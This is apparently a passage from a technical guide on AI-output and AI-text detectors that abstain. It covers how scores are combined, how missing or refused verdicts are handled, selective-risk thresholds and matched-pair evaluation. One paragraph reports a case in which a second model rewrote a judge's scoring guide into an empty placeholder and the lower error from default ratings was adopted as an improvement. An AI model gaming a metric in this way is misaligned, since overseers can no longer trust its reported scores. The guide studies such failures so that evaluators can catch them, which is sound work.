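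A quorum also counts detectors regardless of how good they are. In a separate test on 80 screenshots, Swin labelled every image real, including the 30 that were AI-generated, so its agreement with Nonescape adds little evidence. Requiring all three designs would have made the system abstain on both odd images, but also whenever any one design failed.

These results come from one team's code and two cases of partial failure, so they show that this kind of failure can happen but not how often. An image of a single pixel has no meaningful right answer. The system's fault was being almost certain of something that none of its working detectors supported.

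### When one alarm is enough

Network engineers have a similar problem, because the programs that monitor a network often stop reporting during the very faults they should help to explain. Gaikwad and Pandey (2026), in *The Abstention Protocol*, describe CoreSec, which looks for the cause of network failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Monitoring programs report that a component, such as a switch or cable, is healthy or unhealthy, or they abstain. CoreSec ignores reports that are out of date and merges the rest as follows:

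- It removes the abstentions.
- If any remaining report is "unhealthy", the component is unhealthy.
- If all the remaining reports are "healthy", the component is healthy.
- In any other case, the result is indeterminate.

The order of the reports doesn't affect the result, which is useful when some arrive within seconds and others take minutes. Implementers should follow the rule's formal definition, under which one healthy and one unhealthy report give "unhealthy", rather than the paper's commentary, which says that any disagreement gives "indeterminate".

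We can compare the merge rule and the quorum rule in a system with three detector designs by treating "unhealthy" as "AI" and "healthy" as "real".

| Reports | Merge rule | Quorum of two designs |
|---|---|---|
| One "real", two missing | Real | Abstain |
| One "AI", two missing | AI | Abstain |
| Two "real", one missing | Real | Real, if the system averages the remaining scores |
| One "AI", two "real" | AI | Depends on the scores |
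| All missing | Indeterminate | Abstain |

Because the merge rule removes abstentions first, it can base its consensus on a single report. On the 1 × 1 image, it would have returned "real" on Nonescape's evidence alone. CoreSec guards against this at another stage. Its engineers mark some monitoring programs as essential to a particular check, and the whole check abstains if any of these has no fresh data. For example, the check on the cable between a server and its switch needs a signal from the server's network card.

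Letting a single detector's alarm decide makes sense only if false alarms are rare. Singh and colleagues tested an equivalent rule for images, which takes the highest of the five scores and so flags an image whenever any score is above 0.5. It was right on 71.9% of 2,000 faces, while the best single detector was right on 94.7%. Nonescape alone wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces, so the rule flagged them too. A school that combined several essay detectors in this way would falsely accuse every student whose essay any one of them wrongly flagged.

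CoreSec has a better record. Gaikwad and Pandey report that false positives fell from 18–22% under the previous system to below 1%, across more than 700,000 incidents. However, the engineers who determined the true causes could see CoreSec's answer, so the comparison was not blind. About 60% of its abstentions came from missing data and 39% from conflicting evidence. The abstention rate fell from 10% to 1.5%, mostly because engineers added monitoring programs where data had been missing. They could find these gaps because the log for each abstention lists the programs that lacked fresh data.

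### Detectors built on language models

A detector built on a language model usually replies in text, and another program has to extract the verdict. There may be no verdict to extract, because the request timed out, the model refused to answer, or the reply broke off early. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), which used language models to judge code comments, encountered malformed output, endless repetition and refusals. Some replies were correctly formatted but empty, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted them.

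A default value hides all of these failures. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that could extract answers from only 44% of one model's replies to a question-answering test and counted the other 56% as incorrect. The model's score therefore depended more on the extraction program than on the model's knowledge.

Default ratings can do more damage when another program optimises the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated software from 1 to 5, while a second model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The first model then wrote prose without ratings, and the evaluation program substituted a 3 for every missing rating. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted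 the empty guide as an improvement.

A missing verdict can also change a comparison between systems. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a public leaderboard of AI agents that handle airline customers' requests. The grading program ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way, and the leaderboard recorded every ungraded conversation as a failure. The program graded 98% of one type of agent's conversations but only 51% of another's, which made the second type appear 13 percentage points worse. When Liu graded the remaining conversations by the same rule, the two types tied overall. Liu recommends publishing the share of conversations that the program graded.

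Refusals need their own category because they depend on what the item contains. A network timeout might affect any item, but a model is more likely to refuse material that looks dangerous. In tests for *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Brazilian language model, the model acting as judge refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever answer it was judging. The published average covered only the other four questions, with no note of the omission. A language model that looks for malware could also refuse to examine the most obviously malicious files. Dropping those files from the results would then remove more malicious files than harmless ones.

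Other kinds of missing output can also follow a pattern. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of models that rated a dental-hygiene coach's replies, found that missing scores clustered by judge and by criterion, and, for one judge, in longer prompts. Leaving failures out is safer when they are few and evenly spread. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) excluded failures after checking that score extraction failed for less than 3% of replies from each of seven judges, and at similar rates across test conditions.

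*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether rewording a prompt changes a model's judgement, classifies every reply as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. It never converts a malformed reply to the nearest valid label. It also has to recognise each model family's wording for refusals, since a program that matched only one family's wording would report no refusals from the others. A detector needs two more categories, one for requests that got no reply and one for a model that answers "I cannot tell". That answer is an uncertainty abstention, which retrying is unlikely to resolve.

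Even a well-formed verdict needs checking. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) required judges to give a verdict and a probability for each possible label. A program checked that the verdict was on the list of allowed labels, that the probabilities were finite and summed to 1 within 0.025, and that the verdict had the highest probability. It counted invalid output as an error. The program made up to three attempts when a connection failed temporarily, but it never repaired an invalid answer or asked again to get a better one. Unlimited retries would hide how often the detector fails in use.

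### How evaluation tools treat missing outputs

Evaluation software can lose failures even when the builder has handled them correctly. The documentation for garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for vulnerabilities, specifies that a detector returns either a number or `None`. A score of 0.0 means the detector found no vulnerability, so garak keeps failures separate from negative verdicts, as the image contract does.

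Garak counts outputs it could not score as "nones" and excludes them when calculating the attack success rate, according to garak's *Reporting*. Suppose garak tests 100 outputs, cannot score 40 and finds 6 successful attacks. The reported rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%, but the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on the 40 unscored outputs. If garak cannot score any output for one type of harmful request, the report shows 0/0 and the number of nones, not a success rate of zero.

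Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, treats an unreadable answer differently depending on which model produced it. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an unreadable answer from the model under test normally counts as incorrect. If a grading model produces one, Inspect marks the item as unscored and excludes it from the accuracy figure. A malformed reply from a language-model detector can therefore lower accuracy when the detector is the model under test, but only coverage when it is the grader. Repeated runs can also hide failures. If Inspect runs an item twice, and one run is correct and the other unscored, its default settings record a perfect score and no unscored items. The failure appears only in the results of the individual runs.

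*Scoring attacks*, part of the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit for building AI agents, warns that the `passed` field is always true for attacks that end in an error, even though the toolkit excludes those attacks from its success rate. A program that read this field would count each crash as a successful defence, the same mistake as returning 0.0.

### Fault tests

The following tests would catch most of the faults described here. In the first five, the detector should abstain and record a reason unless enough of its components still work to support a verdict.

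1. Submit an empty file, a corrupt file and a file with the wrong extension, then some readable but extreme inputs, such as a one-pixel image or a one-word essay.
2. Disable each component separately, then disable all the components that share a preprocessing step. Compare any verdict with the scores of the components that still work.
3. Send NaN, infinity and missing values directly to the step that combines the scores, including a case where every score is missing.
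4. For a language-model detector, simulate a timeout, a refusal, a truncated reply, an empty but correctly formatted reply, and a label that is not on the list.
5. Supply a result that is too old to use.
6. Run one known positive and one known negative after every software update and on every type of hardware. Reversed labels or a faulty processor should show up at once.
7. Check that positives, negatives and abstentions add up to the number of items submitted, both in the detector's log and in the evaluation software's report.

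## Setting the threshold for uncertain cases

An uncertain item gives the detector some evidence, unlike an unreadable file, so the builder has to decide how much evidence is enough for a verdict.

Most detectors compute a score before they give a verdict. Suppose an essay detector's score runs from 0 for human-written to 1 for machine-written, and the detector flags an essay when the score is above 0.5. Its confidence is the score for an essay it would flag, and one minus the score for an essay it would clear. If an essay scores 0.07, the detector's confidence that a person wrote it is 0.93.

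With one confidence threshold, say 0.80, the detector gives a verdict only when its confidence is at least 0.80, so it abstains when the score is between 0.20 and 0.80. Two thresholds let the builder require more evidence to accuse than to clear. The accusation penalties used earlier put the thresholds at 0.20 and 0.95.

Google's SynthID Text adds a watermark while a language model is writing, by slightly shifting the model's choices among likely next words according to a secret key. The detector in the open-source version, which Google released in 2024, uses two thresholds to classify text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. The operator sets the thresholds to reach chosen rates of false positives and false negatives. Short or heavily edited texts contain less of the watermark, so they are harder to classify. A result of "not watermarked" does not mean that a person wrote the text,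 because a model without SynthID leaves no such mark.

### A risk-coverage curve from ten essays

Lowering a threshold raises coverage, and usually selective risk too. The table lists ten essays in order of confidence. For each essay, the last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the detector classifies only that essay and those above it.

| Score | Author | Verdict if forced | Confidence | Coverage | Selective risk |
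|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Machine | Machine | 0.99 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.02 | Human | Human | 0.98 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.96 | Machine | Machine | 0.96 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.07 | Human | Human | 0.93 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Human | Machine (wrong) | 0.90 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.14 | Human | Human | 0.86 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.81 | Machine | Machine | 0.81 | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.27 | Machine | Human (wrong) | 0.73 | 80% | 25% |
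| 0.66 | Machine | Machine | 0.66 | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.55 | Human | Machine (wrong) | 0.55 | 100% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It rises overall but falls in places. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.81, for example, adds two correct verdicts, so the risk falls from 20% to 14.3%.

The two thresholds from the accusation costs, 0.20 and 0.95, do better on these essays than any single threshold with the same coverage. They flag two essays and clear three, all correctly, so coverage is 50% and risk is zero. A single threshold with 50% coverage has a risk of 20%, because it wrongly flags the human-written essay that scored 0.90.

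A builder can choose a point on the curve in two ways:

- Fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage. If the limit is 15%, the best threshold is 0.81, with 70% coverage. If the limit is 10%, it is 0.93, with 40% coverage.
- Fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. If the detector must decide at least 60% of essays, the best threshold is again 0.81, because the risk at 70% coverage is lower than at 60%.

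Fixing the risk suits a school that knows how many wrong verdicts it will tolerate, while fixing the coverage suits one whose teachers can review only, say, 100 essays in every 1,000. The second school can set its threshold without labelled essays by finding the confidence level that 90% of a recent batch reaches, but it needs labels to estimate the risk.

Neither method requires a number for how bad each kind of error is. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that such numbers are often hard to state, and give the example of a self-driving system that must decide when to hand control back to the driver.

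### A threshold with a guaranteed risk

The best threshold on ten essays may be a poor one for the next thousand. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, allows for this by comparing the target with a cautious upper bound on the risk. It works as follows:

1. Train the detector and fix its measure of confidence. Then collect m labelled items that played no part in the training, called the calibration set. Choose a target risk r\* and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail.
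2. Sort the calibration items by confidence and use the middle item's confidence as the first threshold.
3. Count the items at or above the threshold, n, and the errors among them, e.
4. Find the upper bound b that solves the equation below, where k is log₂ m rounded up, the number of thresholds the search will try.
5. If b is below r\*, lower the threshold to decide more items. Otherwise raise it. Each new threshold lies halfway through the remaining range.
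6. After k thresholds, output the last one with its bound.

Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors among n items if the true error rate is b. If that probability is very small, a true rate of b or higher is hard to reconcile with the data. Dividing δ by k accounts for the repeated attempts, since each extra threshold is another chance to see few errors by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is then within the bound at every threshold the search tried.

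When data are scarce, the bound can be far above the observed error rate. The detector made no errors on the four essays it was most confident about, but with δ at 5% and four thresholds to try, the bound for those four is 67%. With 1,000 calibration essays, the search tries ten thresholds. The detector would then need at least 104 decided essays without an error to guarantee a risk below 5%, or 528 to guarantee a risk below 1%.

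The published procedure has two problems. It outputs the last threshold it tried, even if that one missed the target. Since the guarantee covers every threshold tried, keeping the one with the highest coverage among those that met the target is safer. The search can also miss a good threshold when the curve is uneven. If it used the raw risks in the table with a target of 15%, it would try thresholds of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.93, settle on 40% coverage, and never reach the 70% available at 0.81.

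Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.5% of images correctly. They calibrated on about 5,000 images, tested on about 5,000 others, and set δ to 0.1%.

| Target risk | Guaranteed bound | Risk on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
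| 4% | 3.99% | 3.80% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 6.00% | 5.72% | 97.8% |

The guarantee assumes that future items come from the same source as the calibration set, with each item drawn independently. Randomly splitting one image collection ensures this. The assumption fails if a school calibrates on last year's essays and students have since switched to a new language model.

The procedure also doesn't guarantee any level of coverage, so a detector can meet its target by deciding almost no items. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that even the bound can end up far from the target if the confidence measure ranks items badly enough.

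Finally, the guarantee covers all verdicts together. At a selective risk of 5%, about 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and all 50 could be false accusations. A school can limit false accusations separately by applying the same kind of bound to human-written essays alone. For example, Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. That would put its false-alarm rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, if its threshold was fixed in advance and the passages were independent. The passages came from only 99 authors, so the real uncertainty is greater.

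### How conformal methods differ

Conformal prediction gives each item a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In a common version, the builder scores how badly the true label fits each calibration item, for example as one minus the probability the detector gave that label, and sets the cut-off at roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. The set for a new item contains every label that scores at or below the cut-off, and it will contain the right label about 90% of the time.

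A detector with two labels can treat a prediction set with one label as a verdict and a set with both as an abstention. It also has reason to abstain when the set is empty, because neither label fits well.

The 90% guarantee applies to all items, including the abstentions. Suppose 600 of 1,000 essays get one label and 400 get both. The 400 sets with both labels always contain the right one, so all of the roughly 100 permitted errors can fall among the 600 verdicts. The selective risk would then be about 16.7%, even though the guarantee holds. Papers on conformal methods confusingly call the 90% "coverage".

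*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) describes extensions that control other quantities. Learn then Test chooses a threshold through a series of statistical tests and can control many kinds of risk. Conformal Risk Control limits the average of a chosen loss, such as the rate of missed targets. Standard conformal methods need calibration data that resemble future data, though some newer versions adjust to change over time.

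### Why real detectors fall short of the ideal order

For any target risk, the coverage depends on how well the confidence measure separates right verdicts from wrong ones. An ideal measure would put every right verdict above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot express the resulting accuracy as a function of coverage c and the accuracy a that the detector would have if it decided everything:

ideal accuracy = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

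The ten-essay detector is 70% accurate when forced to decide every case. With ideal ordering, its accuracy would therefore be 100% at 70% coverage and 87.5% at 80% coverage. Its actual accuracy is 85.7% at 70% coverage and 75% at 80% coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot trace this gap to five sources. The examples below apply them to an essay detector.

| Source of the gap | Example | Possible remedy |
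|---|---|---|
| Items that nobody could classify reliably | A one-line thank-you note | Repeated or cleaner labels, where the labels are at fault |
| A model too simple for the task | A detector that only counts common words | A larger model |
| Confidence in the wrong order | High confidence on a human essay in a formal style | A better confidence signal |
| Too little data | A threshold chosen from ten essays | More calibration data |
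| Changed conditions and imperfect training | Essays from a new language model | Adapting the detector to the new data |

The five terms sum to an upper bound on the gap, so they do not show exactly how much each source contributes. They also interact, since a better model often ranks its verdicts better too.

The analysis also explains why a common fix does little. Builders often calibrate scores so that, for example, verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A popular method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant. In a two-class detector, this changes the confidence values but not their order, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. With more classes, the method can reorder items, but Rabanser and Papernot conclude that this rarely helps much. In their experiments, only calibration methods that also used features of the item improved the order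 meaningfully.

Calibration still matters for the cost rule, which uses the score as a probability. If a machine wrote only 70% of the essays that score 0.95, a threshold of 0.95 allows far more false accusations than the builder intended.

### Choosing a confidence signal

The simplest signal is the top probability, which is the highest value the model assigns to any class. It requires no extra computation. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that setting a threshold only requires these values to rank predictions well by how likely they are to be correct, even if, as critics object, they are not true probabilities.

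They compared the top probability with a method based on dropout, which runs each image through the network several times, switching off random parts each time, and treats variation in the outputs as uncertainty. The two signals performed almost identically on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the top probability and more than 20% with the dropout method.

If a detector built on a language model gives no usable probability, the builder can ask it the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as its confidence. If eight of ten replies are "machine", the confidence is 0.8. This takes ten requests and measures only variation between replies, so it would not reveal a consistent bias, such as Euston's tendency to reject true mathematical statements. The method also fails if the model always picks its most likely next word, because the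 replies will then be nearly identical whatever the evidence.

An ensemble is several copies of a model trained from different random starting points. The variance of their scores measures uncertainty. The copies usually share a design and training data, so they can all make the same mistake with high confidence. Models with different designs are less likely to make the same mistake, but their agreement is useful only if each has some skill, which Swin lacked on screenshots.

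### When a stricter threshold makes results worse

Doku compared several signals under changing conditions, using MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted users' ratings and withheld its least confident predictions. The task is recommendation, but choosing which predictions to withhold is the same problem for a detector.

The first signal was the number of past ratings for a user or film. It worked when the model was tested on users it had never seen. Withholding the 25% of predictions that were for the films with the fewest ratings reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars, and error fell with each increase in abstention.

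It failed when the model learned from early ratings and predicted later ones. The table gives the typical error, in stars, on the remaining predictions.

| Signal | None withheld | 10% withheld | 25% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Error predicted by a second model | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 |
| Disagreement among five copies | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

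When the number of past ratings was the signal for abstaining, abstaining on 10% of predictions helped slightly, but abstaining on 25% gave worse results than never abstaining. Doku argues that the number of ratings measures missing data, while many of the later errors came from changed circumstances. A user with hundreds of old ratings looks predictable even if her taste has changed. An AI-text detector could make the same mistake with an essay that closely resembles its training data but comes from a newer model.

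Disagreement among five copies did best, though it reduced the error by only about 2%. The differences are small and come from one dataset. The random choice varied by up to 0.004 stars across all the levels Doku tested, so the rise of 0.014 stars for past ratings is probably real, but smaller changes may be noise.

Doku also warns against training a second model to recognise cases where the first will make large errors. Given one such case and one ordinary case, a model of this kind ranked them correctly 71% of the time on its training data but only about 62% on later ratings. The drop is substantial, but predicted error was still a better signal than past ratings in the table, so the evidence supports retesting such models rather than abandoning them.

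The theorem in the paper's title gives the condition under which a stricter threshold can never reduce accuracy: accuracy within any band of confidence must be no higher than accuracy above the band. The ten essays don't meet this condition, because the detector was right on both essays with confidence from 0.81 to 0.86 but on only four of the five above them. Raising the threshold to 0.90 therefore removes two correct verdicts and keeps the wrong one.

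A builder can check the condition by sorting labelled items into bands by confidence score and comparing the bands' accuracy. If each band has few items, chance will produce some failures. A failure may also come from a badly built score. In Doku's test on advertising data, hand-chosen weights put more eventual buyers in the low-confidence group than in the middle one. A model that learned its weights from the same features removed the problem.

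A system can pass the check and still decide too few cases to be useful. Doku also tested a system that assigns 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. Its accuracy rose at every step, from 34.8% with no abstentions to 98.6% at the strictest threshold, where it decided about 90 of the stays.

### SIFT's certified threshold

SIFT, the detector of unfaithful reasoning mentioned earlier, uses Geifman and El-Yaniv's approach. It reads a language model's internal activations while the model reasons, and abstains when the reasoning looks too unlike SIFT's training data.

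Before the experiment, SIFT's developers set a target of at most 25% selective risk while deciding at least 60% of the reasoning samples. The detector met the risk target, with a bound of 24.9%, but decided only 50% of the samples. It needed a looser risk target of 30% to decide 61%. It abstains on about 51% of samples at its certified setting.

Almost a quarter of "certified" verdicts can therefore be wrong. When SIFT had to decide every sample, its error rate was 32.1%, so abstaining on half of them reduced the rate only modestly. The certificate is also weaker than it looks, because it uses an approximation that becomes exact only with unlimited data and assumes that samples are independent. The 14,996 samples are versions of just 750 questions, and *SIFT* acknowledges that versions of the same question are not independent.

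Two other figures in the preprint seem to show a simpler detector beating SIFT by a wide margin. SIFT's selective risk is 15.2% at half coverage, while the simpler detector's is 5.8% at full coverage. The preprint attributes both figures to the same set of smoothed curves, but those curves cannot support the comparison, for three reasons:

- They run in the wrong direction. SIFT's risk falls from 15.2% at 50% coverage to 7.7% at 70%, although the main results put it at 20.3% at 45% coverage and 27.8% at 65%. The preprint justifies the smoothing with a proof that a looser risk target never reduces coverage, which does not imply that risk falls as coverage rises.
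- The 5.8% is incompatible with the simpler detector's other results. About 43% of the samples were unfaithful. Even if every error fell in that group, a detector with a 5.8% error rate would rank at least 86% of faithful-unfaithful pairs correctly. The preprint reports 78%.
- The text still contains notes marking revised passages, and one of them says that these two figures replaced "illustrative constants".

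The cost calculation described earlier also uses these figures, and it favoured abstaining on 40–50% of items when misses are serious. The method is still sound, but builders should not rely on those percentages. The preprint itself contradicts them by recommending at most 10% abstention for high-stakes systems in use.

In the detailed results, random variation between training runs accounts for 82% of the instability in one of the six detectors, but only 27% to 30% in the other five, including SIFT. The abstract's figure of over 80% therefore holds for only one detector. Averaging several copies did make every detector more stable.

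SIFT's developers call its 51% abstention rate "unacceptable for most deployment scenarios". They recommend using it to find uncertain reasoning that a person should review, not as a standalone detector. For systems that must decide most cases, they prefer an ensemble of four copies of a simpler detector, which did almost as well on their combined score and took less compute to train.

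## Measuring on matched pairs how often the detector decides

A detector's log shows how many items received a verdict, but not whether the verdicts separate targets from other items. A program that calls every essay machine-written has 100% coverage. Its accuracy is just the share of essays that are machine-written, so it is 50% if half of them are and 80% if four-fifths are.

Matched pairs expose such a program. Both members have the same topic and about the same difficulty, so topic and difficulty can't explain a difference in the detector's answers. A detector that always gives the same answer picks neither member. The table shows what some useless strategies would score on pairs. Its last column counts an undecided pair as half a right pick.

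| Strategy | Items right | Pairs with both members right | Decisive-pair coverage | Decisive accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 0% | none | 50% |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 0% | none | 50% |
| Random verdicts | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three strategies get the same overall score. Random verdicts differ from the other two in coverage, and those two differ from each other in the number of abstentions.

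*DecisionPivot* contains many such questions. One asks whether a product meets several conditions, including a price with shipping below 500.84 Swedish kronor. Shipping costs 24.03 kronor in the first version, for a total of 500.83, and 24.05 in the second, for a total of 500.85, so the correct answer changes from yes to no. A model called Perplexity Decider put the probability of "yes" at 0.86 for the first version and 0.84 for the second. It therefore answered "yes" to both, which is right for the first version but leaves the pair undecided.

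This failure is common. Clef flash, a model from Cloudflare, answered 50.7% of the benchmark's items correctly, compared with 39.6% for random guessing (the guessing rate is below 50% because some questions have more than two options). But it answered every item correctly in only 12.5% of the groups, compared with 16.1% for guessing. Of the 40 decision models tested, 19 did worse than guessing on groups, though some of these could not process all the inputs.

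### Building the pairs

The usual way to make a matched pair is to start with one item and change only the target property. *DecisionPivot* does this with a program that writes both versions. Cheng and colleagues took true statements from research papers and generated a corrupted version of each. Chudasama and colleagues used memory snapshots from virtual machines, with one snapshot of a clean machine and one of the same configuration after infection.

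Essays are harder to pair because an evaluator cannot change the author without changing the text. The evaluator can still hold the topic fixed by matching a student's essay with a machine's essay on the same assignment, at the same length and level of English. But the results apply only to the kind of machine writing tested, and a detector may succeed by relying on some other difference between the essays.

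Before using the pairs, the evaluator should check three things.

**Label accuracy.** For each family of questions in *DecisionPivot*, someone who had not read the generating program wrote a separate solver, which agreed with all 600 answers. The memory snapshots had no comparable check. A fixed set of forensic rules flagged something suspicious in every supposedly clean snapshot. In the pair for the WannaCry ransomware, the rules flagged nine signs of injected code in the clean snapshot and seven in the infected one. Chudasama and colleagues conclude that the clean labels are unverified, which does not mean they are wrong. If a "clean" snapshot is actually infected, a detector that flags both members of the pair is right, but the test records the pair as undecided.

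Cheng and colleagues warn that a badly made corruption can be so obvious that surface features give it away, or so severe that the statement becomes meaningless instead of false. An evaluator can test whether surface features distinguish the members of a pair by running simple programs that use only the length or vocabulary of each item. *DecisionPivot* ran several simple programs, and those that ignored the content scored close to chance. A rule that used part of the content did much better on the task of deciding whether a model's request to another program was valid. It checked only the request's format and was right for 91.7% of items.

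**Are the pairs separate from the training data and from each other?** The two members of a pair are so similar that training on one reveals a lot about the other, so both must be in the training data or both in the test data. Euston's training statements came from papers posted up to December 2025, and its evaluation sets came from papers posted between February and May 2026. Cheng and colleagues also searched for shared identifiers, titles and text, and found none. They took only one pair from each paper, so it is reasonable to treat the 200 test pairs as independent.

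### What counts as a decisive pair

An evaluator can define "decisive" in at least three ways:

- **Different verdicts.** The detector examines each member separately and calls one positive and the other negative.
- **A score gap.** The two scores differ by at least a set amount, ε. The member with the higher score is the detector's pick.
- **The same choice in both orders.** The detector sees both members together and picks one. The evaluator then swaps their positions and asks again, and the pair is decisive only if the detector picks the same member both times.

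The rule for counting a pair as decided should match how people will use the detector. A teacher has only one essay to judge, so an essay detector has to give the two essays in a pair different verdicts. Counting a score gap or a direct comparison makes sense for a tool that compares two versions of a proof, or a computer's memory on two dates.

The choice of rule can change coverage greatly. On 2,400 pairs in *DecisionPivot*, Perplexity Decider gave the higher probability of "yes" to the right member in 92.3% of pairs, but answered both members correctly in only 74.1%. A rule that accepts any score gap therefore gives coverage of at least 92.3%. Under the different-verdicts rule, a pair is decisive if both answers are right or both are wrong. Both can be wrong only if the model also ranked the members wrongly, which happened in at most 7.7% of pairs, so coverage is between 74.1% and 81.8%.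 Clef 27B ranked 78.6% of pairs correctly but got both answers right in only 25.0%, so its coverage under the same rule is between 25.0% and 46.4%.

Moving the threshold recovers little of this difference. *DecisionPivot* searched for the single threshold that worked best on the test pairs, which overstates the models' performance. Even so, the share of pairs with both answers right rose only from 74.1% to 74.2% for Perplexity Decider and from 25.0% to 30.6% for Clef 27B. A single threshold can separate scores of 0.86 and 0.84, or 0.09 and 0.07, but not both pairs.

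An evaluator who uses a score gap has to fix ε before the run. A sensible minimum is the change in score when the detector examines the same item twice, since a smaller gap could be noise.

The both-orders rule guards against position bias, the tendency to pick a member of the pair because it comes first or second. A judge that always picks the second has zero coverage under this rule. But some guesses still pass. A judge that flips a coin each time will pick the same member in both orders for half of the pairs, and half of those picks will be right.

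### Three kinds of undecided pair

Undecided pairs need separate counts because they have different causes and remedies.

| Kind | What happened | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing verdict | The detector abstained or failed on at least one member | Repair the fault, or gather more evidence |
| Tied scores | The gap between the scores was below ε | Record more decimal places, or compare the members directly |
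| Same verdict | The detector called both members positive, or both negative | Adjust the threshold, or compare the members directly |

If the detector gives a positive verdict on one member of a matched pair and abstains on the other, it is safer to count the pair as undecided than as a pick for the first member. The detector may have abstained because of a timeout, which is not evidence about which member has the target property.

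Direct comparison can resolve many ties, as it did in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, though some of the resulting picks will be wrong.

### Running the test

1. Fix the list of pairs, the rule for a decisive pair, ε if the rule needs it, and the number of attempts allowed for each item.
2. Run the detector on every member. If it examines items separately, shuffle them so that the two members of a pair do not arrive together.
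3. Put each pair into one of five groups: right pick, wrong pick, missing verdict, tied scores or same verdict.
4. Check that the five counts add up to the number of pairs on the original list.

*DecisionPivot* applies the same principle to its accuracy figures by counting a failed or missing answer as wrong instead of dropping the item.

Let N be the number of pairs on the list, R the right picks, W the wrong picks and U the undecided pairs. In these symbols, the two measures defined at the start and the overall score are:

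decisive-pair coverage C = (R + W) / N

decisive accuracy A = R / (R + W)

overall score S = (R + U/2) / N = 1/2 + C × (A − 1/2)

The last form shows how the score combines coverage and accuracy. A detector with 41% coverage and 84% accuracy on the pairs it decides has almost the same score as one that decides every pair and is right on 64% of them.

Coverage and decisive accuracy are proportions, so each can have an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval. For k successes in n trials, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) to the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). In most spreadsheets, BETA.INV(0.025, k, n − k + 1) gives the lower end. For coverage, k is R + W and n is N. For decisive accuracy, k is R and n is R + W, so low coverage also makes the accuracy less certain. The lower end is 0% if k is zero, and the upper end is 100% if k equals n.

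An undecided pair counts as one half in the overall score, so the score is not a proportion. The standard error of the mean of the N pair scores, each 0, ½ or 1, gives an approximate confidence interval, as does resampling whole pairs.

### Euston's 200 pairs

Cheng and colleagues published percentages for three models: the untrained base model, an early version of Euston trained on less data, and Euston itself. The counts below follow from those percentages, and the brackets give 95% intervals calculated as above.

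| | Base model | Early version | Euston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right picks | 17 | 59 | 69 |
| Wrong picks | 25 | 24 | 13 |
| Undecided pairs | 158 | 117 | 118 |
| Decisive-pair coverage | 21% (15.6–27.3) | 42% (34.6–48.7) | 41% (34.1–48.2) |
| Decisive accuracy | 40.5% (25.6–56.7) | 71.1% (60.1–80.5) | 84.1% (74.4–91.3) |
| Overall score | 48.0% (44.8–51.2) | 58.8% (54.5–63.0) | 64.0% (60.0–68.0) |

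The base model's accuracy of 40.5% is consistent with guessing, since it is based on 42 pairs and the interval includes 50%. The early version and Euston have almost the same coverage, so Euston's higher accuracy did not come from deciding fewer pairs. However, the two models may have decided different pairs, and their intervals overlap.

Training also changed why pairs went undecided. The base model ran out of space before reaching a verdict on 38% of statements, and the published rates imply that at least 81 of its 158 undecided pairs had a missing verdict, so at most 77 had the same verdict twice. Only one of Euston's undecided pairs had a missing verdict, and 117 had the same verdict twice, about 89 with two verdicts of "false" and about 28 with two of "true". The number of same-verdict pairs therefore rose even though coverage nearly doubled. Giving Euston more space would hardly help,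 since it already finishes almost every answer.

Selecting pairs with different verdicts raises accuracy by itself, so the 84.1% is weaker evidence than it seems for Cheng and colleagues' view that Euston has learned to recognise when it knows the answer. Euston picks correctly when both its verdicts are correct and wrongly when both are incorrect. It called 48.5% of true statements true and 79% of false statements false. If its verdicts on the two members of a pair were unrelated, it would pick correctly in 0.485 × 0.79, or 38.3%, of pairs and wrongly in about 10.6%. Its decisive accuracy would then be about 78%, even with no ability to recognise which pairs it could judge. The observed 84.1% is only six points higher, and its interval includes 78%.

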